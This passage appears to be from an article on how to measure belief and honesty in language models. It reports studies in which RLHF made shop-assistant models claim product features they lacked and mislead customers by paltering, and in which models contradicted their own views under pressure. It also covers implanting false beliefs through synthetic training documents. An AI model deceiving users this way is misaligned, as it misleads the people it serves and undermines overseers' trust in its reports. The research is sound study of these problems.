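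Researchers cannot easily use bets or scoring rules, since a model can't collect the money and it isn't clear that it would want it. Herrmann and Levinstein also wrote that models show little behaviour besides producing text. That is less true now that developers let models run programs and carry out long tasks, so researchers can compare a model's stated credence with a choice that should depend on it. Suppose a model says there is a 30 per cent chance that a disk will fail, and its instructions say that losing the data would cost ten times as much as making a copy. It should then make the copy. If it doesn't, its stated credence may not be guiding its choice, or the model may not be weighing the costs as instructed. This is the old problem of separating belief from desire, but here a researcher can vary the stated costs hundreds of times and start the model from the same state each time.

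### A rater who rewards only "yes"

Rewarding a model's answers does not determine its beliefs, as an invented example shows. A model is asked whether each of 100 roads is open. Only 30 are, but a rater gives the model a point whenever it answers "yes". For each road, the model also has to send a van by the best route, which depends on whether the road is open. It earns a point for each van it sends the right way.

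Suppose training produces a model that believes every road is open. It earns 100 points for its answers but gets only 30 of the vans right, so it scores 130. A second model keeps accurate estimates of which roads are open but learns to answer "yes" every time. It also earns 100 points for its answers, but it gets all 100 vans right and scores 200. A third model has accurate estimates and reports them honestly. It earns 30 points for its answers and 100 for the vans, so it scores 130, the same as the model with false beliefs.

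Without the vans, the model that believes every road is open and the model that only says so both earn 100 points, so the reward does not favour either one. If each van were worth *w* points, the model with accurate estimates would earn 70*w* more points than the other. The pressure to keep the estimates accurate therefore depends on how much that accuracy adds to the reward for other tasks.

These scores show which model would earn the most points, but not which one training would produce. Reinforcement changes a model's internal connections. If the same internal state affects both the answers and the routes, making "yes" more likely may alter that state, and the model may start sending vans down closed roads. Alston's offer failed because money is not evidence, but training can change a model's estimates without convincing it of anything. Only the points lost for badly routed vans would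 tend to restore those estimates.

### An assistant that wants a good rating

A model that answers "yes" to every question does not need to use its estimates of what is true. This is not quite lying, because a liar has to keep track of the truth to avoid it. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt called speech that is indifferent to truth "bullshit", and *Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested whether RLHF produces it.

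In their experiment, a model worked as an assistant in an imaginary shop. A customer wanted a product with a certain feature and could see only the prices of three items. Across 3,600 scenarios, the researchers varied whether the assistant knew that the cheapest item had the feature, knew that it didn't, or didn't know either way. They compared small models from Meta's Llama family before and after RLHF that rewarded immediate customer satisfaction, and used another language model to classify what the assistant claimed.

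When the item lacked the feature, Llama-3-8b claimed otherwise 11.8 per cent of the time before the training and 67.9 per cent afterwards. When the model had no information about the feature, the rate at which it said the item had it rose from 20.9 to 84.5 per cent. After the training, more than 80 per cent of replies got the highest satisfaction rating.

To find out whether the models had come to believe these claims, the researchers put the same matter to them as a multiple-choice question. They took the probability a model gave to the first word or symbol of its answer as the strength of its belief. They then calculated a "Bullshit Index",

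*I* = 1 − |*r*|,

where *r* is the correlation between these beliefs and what the model claimed to the customer. The index is near 0 for a model that says what it believes, and also for one that reliably says the opposite. It is near 1 if the claims have nothing to do with the beliefs. It rose by 0.285 after the training. Liang and colleagues conclude that the model had not become confused about the truth so much as uncommitted to reporting it, like the model that knows which roads are closed and says they are open.

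A higher index does not always mean more indifference. Suppose a model's credences are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and it claims that a product has a feature whenever its credence is above 0.5. The index is then about 0.13. If training lowers the threshold to 0.05, the index rises to about 0.62, although every claim still depends entirely on the model's credence. The shop assistant may therefore have become much more willing to say "yes" while still consulting its information.

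The measure of belief also relies on the model's answers, in this case to multiple-choice questions. The training rewarded conversation with customers, so it could have left these answers unchanged simply because nobody was rating them. Treating them as the model's beliefs assumes that they come from the internal state that guides the rest of its behaviour. A stronger test would alter that state and check whether both kinds of answer change.

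The index would also fail to detect "paltering", which is misleading people without making a false claim. For example, an assistant might say that a fund has historically shown strong returns but leave out its high risks. Liang and colleagues found that paltering became more common after the training and nearly twice as damaging to the customer's choices. But people often disagreed about which replies counted as paltering or other forms of bullshit, so these results are less certain than the ones about false claims.

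### Pressure to say something false

A model may give a false answer because it is mistaken or because it is dishonest. Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) try to separate the two in *The MASK Benchmark* by asking a model for its view and then putting it under pressure to say something else. They count the model as accurate if its view is correct, and as honest if it keeps to that view under pressure.

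The test has over 1,500 examples, which *Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* (2025) sorts into six groups. Some examples give the model a reason to deny a well-known fact, and others ask it to invent statistics, write disinformation, continue a draft containing falsehoods or stand by a false statement it has already made. In the remaining group, the model's instructions privately give it facts and encourage it to tell the user something different.

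Ren and colleagues found that larger models had more accurate views but were not more honest. Many leading models that did well on existing truthfulness tests often contradicted their own stated views under pressure. This supports the distinction between knowing an answer and being disposed to give it, and shows why a test that only counts correct answers can't measure honesty.

The pressure in these examples comes from the text the model receives and doesn't change the model's connections, so in this respect it is more like an incentive than reinforcement. The surveys of partisans used payment for the opposite purpose, to make answers more sincere. In both cases the researchers assume that one of the two answers is closer to what the respondent believes. But a model might answer even a neutral question with whatever its training rewarded. In the examples with private facts, the researchers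 don't ask for the model's view and assume that it believes what its instructions say.

A model that contradicts its stated view isn't always lying. Someone who asks it to continue a false draft may want fiction or an example of propaganda. If the model complies, then like an actor on stage, it may not be asserting anything.

### Whether a chatbot can assert anything

Some philosophers think that models never assert anything. Bernard Williams thought that to assert something is to decide to say it, whether or not one believes it. On his view, a machine that has no beliefs and makes no decisions could produce sentences but could not lie.

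Williams and Bayne (2024), in *Chatting with Bots*, find good arguments both for and against the view that chatbots make assertions. A chatbot's functions include giving people information, and it can switch between stating facts, asking questions and telling stories. It will often defend a claim when someone challenges it, and withdraw the claim if the challenge is good. But it may not understand what it says or intend anything by it. Patrick Butlin and Emanuel Viebahn add that people who assert falsehoods suffer when others stop trusting them. A thermometer that recalibrated itself after enough complaints would respond to criticism, but a loss of trust wouldn't be bad for it, and they think the same is true of present chatbots. Williams and Bayne propose an intermediate category, "proto-assertion", which they base on how children learn to assert things.

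Almotahari (2025), in *Cooperative Speech, Semantic Competence, and AI*, argues that language models can't make assertions. In his view, people pass on knowledge by assertion because speakers care about getting things right for their listeners, which is a form of respect. If models had this attitude towards us, we would owe them respect in return. He thinks we don't, so he concludes that they lack it. But he uses "assertion" for a particular way of passing on knowledge. Someone who takes it to mean simply presenting a claim as true need not accept his conclusion, and the shop assistant misled its customers on either view.

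A speaker who asserts something also represents themselves as believing it, which is why Moore's sentences are absurd. *Assertion and Belief* (Zheng, Cao and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the judgements of 12 language models reflect this, using 200 simple statements about a speaker's surroundings. A character called Robin says, for example, "The side gate is closed, but I don't believe that," and the model has to judge whether this makes sense. Nearly all the models accepted such sentences less often than ones ending "but that's okay" and more often than contradictions ending "but it isn't". People rank the three in the same order.

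The models responded to whether Robin was asserting that the gate was closed, not simply to a familiar string of words. They usually gave the same verdict on rephrased versions of the sentence. When Robin was reading the first half aloud from a worksheet and then adding her own comment, acceptance rose by 40 points on average, or by 53 points when the models reasoned before answering. The same change raised acceptance of the "that's okay" sentences by only 15 points, or 6 points with reasoning.

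Zheng and colleagues then described 12 situations for Robin and asked the models what she would say in each. Separately, they gave the models her words and asked which situation she was probably in. The answers often didn't match. If Robin has good engineering evidence that a glass walkway is safe but doesn't believe it, most models predicted that she would say it isn't safe, and many ruled out "It is safe, but I don't believe it." Yet when given that sentence, the same models answered that someone in her position might have said it. When the models reasoned first, they made this kind of mistake in 27 to 58 per cent of the situations where they had ruled the sentence out, depending on the model family. Some models named Moore in most of their written reasoning. Zheng and colleagues conclude that the models have learned the paradox as a fact about sentences, and do not work it out by reasoning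 about the speaker.

That may be right, though people might also give mismatched answers if asked the two questions separately. The study assumes these ratings show how a model understands what a speaker is doing. It doesn't test the model's own beliefs, because Robin is always the speaker. The shop assistant came closer to producing a Moorean sentence of its own when it told customers that a product had a feature, then gave that claim a low probability as an answer to a multiple-choice question.

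### Changing one answer or supplying many documents

A model's errors can also be corrected one at a time. Hase and colleagues did this by adjusting a model's connections until it gave the right answer. With a standard method, this worked for 98 per cent of the wrong answers in their set of facts about people. But the correction carried over to only 69 per cent of rephrased questions, and the model kept just 41 per cent of its answers to unrelated questions about the same person. Correcting which award someone had won, for example, could change the model's answer about where she had studied. Their own method raised these figures to 81 and 48 per cent, but corrected fewer of the original errors.

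When they changed the models' verdicts on thousands of claims one at a time, they saw no sensible pattern in which other verdicts changed. The model had replaced one answer with another without working out what followed from it. Hofweber and colleagues point out that such a change is imposed on the model from outside and is not a response to evidence. It is more like the threat that simply causes a belief than an argument.

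Stewart Slocum and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, compared directly editing a language model with training it on documents that treated a false claim as true. Another language model wrote the documents. The researchers judged how deeply the trained model believed the claim by testing whether it used the claim in related questions, including estimates several steps removed from it, and whether it kept to the claim when challenged or told to examine it critically. They also used probes to check whether the model represented the claim internally in the same way as things it had learned in ordinary training.

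By these tests, training the model on documents often produced deep belief in a claim, while stating the claim in its instructions or editing its connections directly did not. Training on documents worked less well for claims that contradicted basic knowledge about the world. Questioning dislodged these claims more easily, and they were represented differently inside the model. Bennett's volunteers in Credam also failed to acquire beliefs of this kind.

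These tests assume that a belief affects conclusions on other topics, survives criticism and resembles the model's other beliefs internally. Surviving criticism is the least convincing of the three, because a model could learn to defend a sentence without relying on it for anything else, as people do with some of their opinions. Using the claim in an estimate that the documents never mention is better evidence, since the model has to combine it with other information. The probes could still be detecting what the documents commonly assert, as Levinstein and Herrmann warned. Giving the model a practical task that depends on the claim, without asking about it, would help show whether the model relies on the claim there too.
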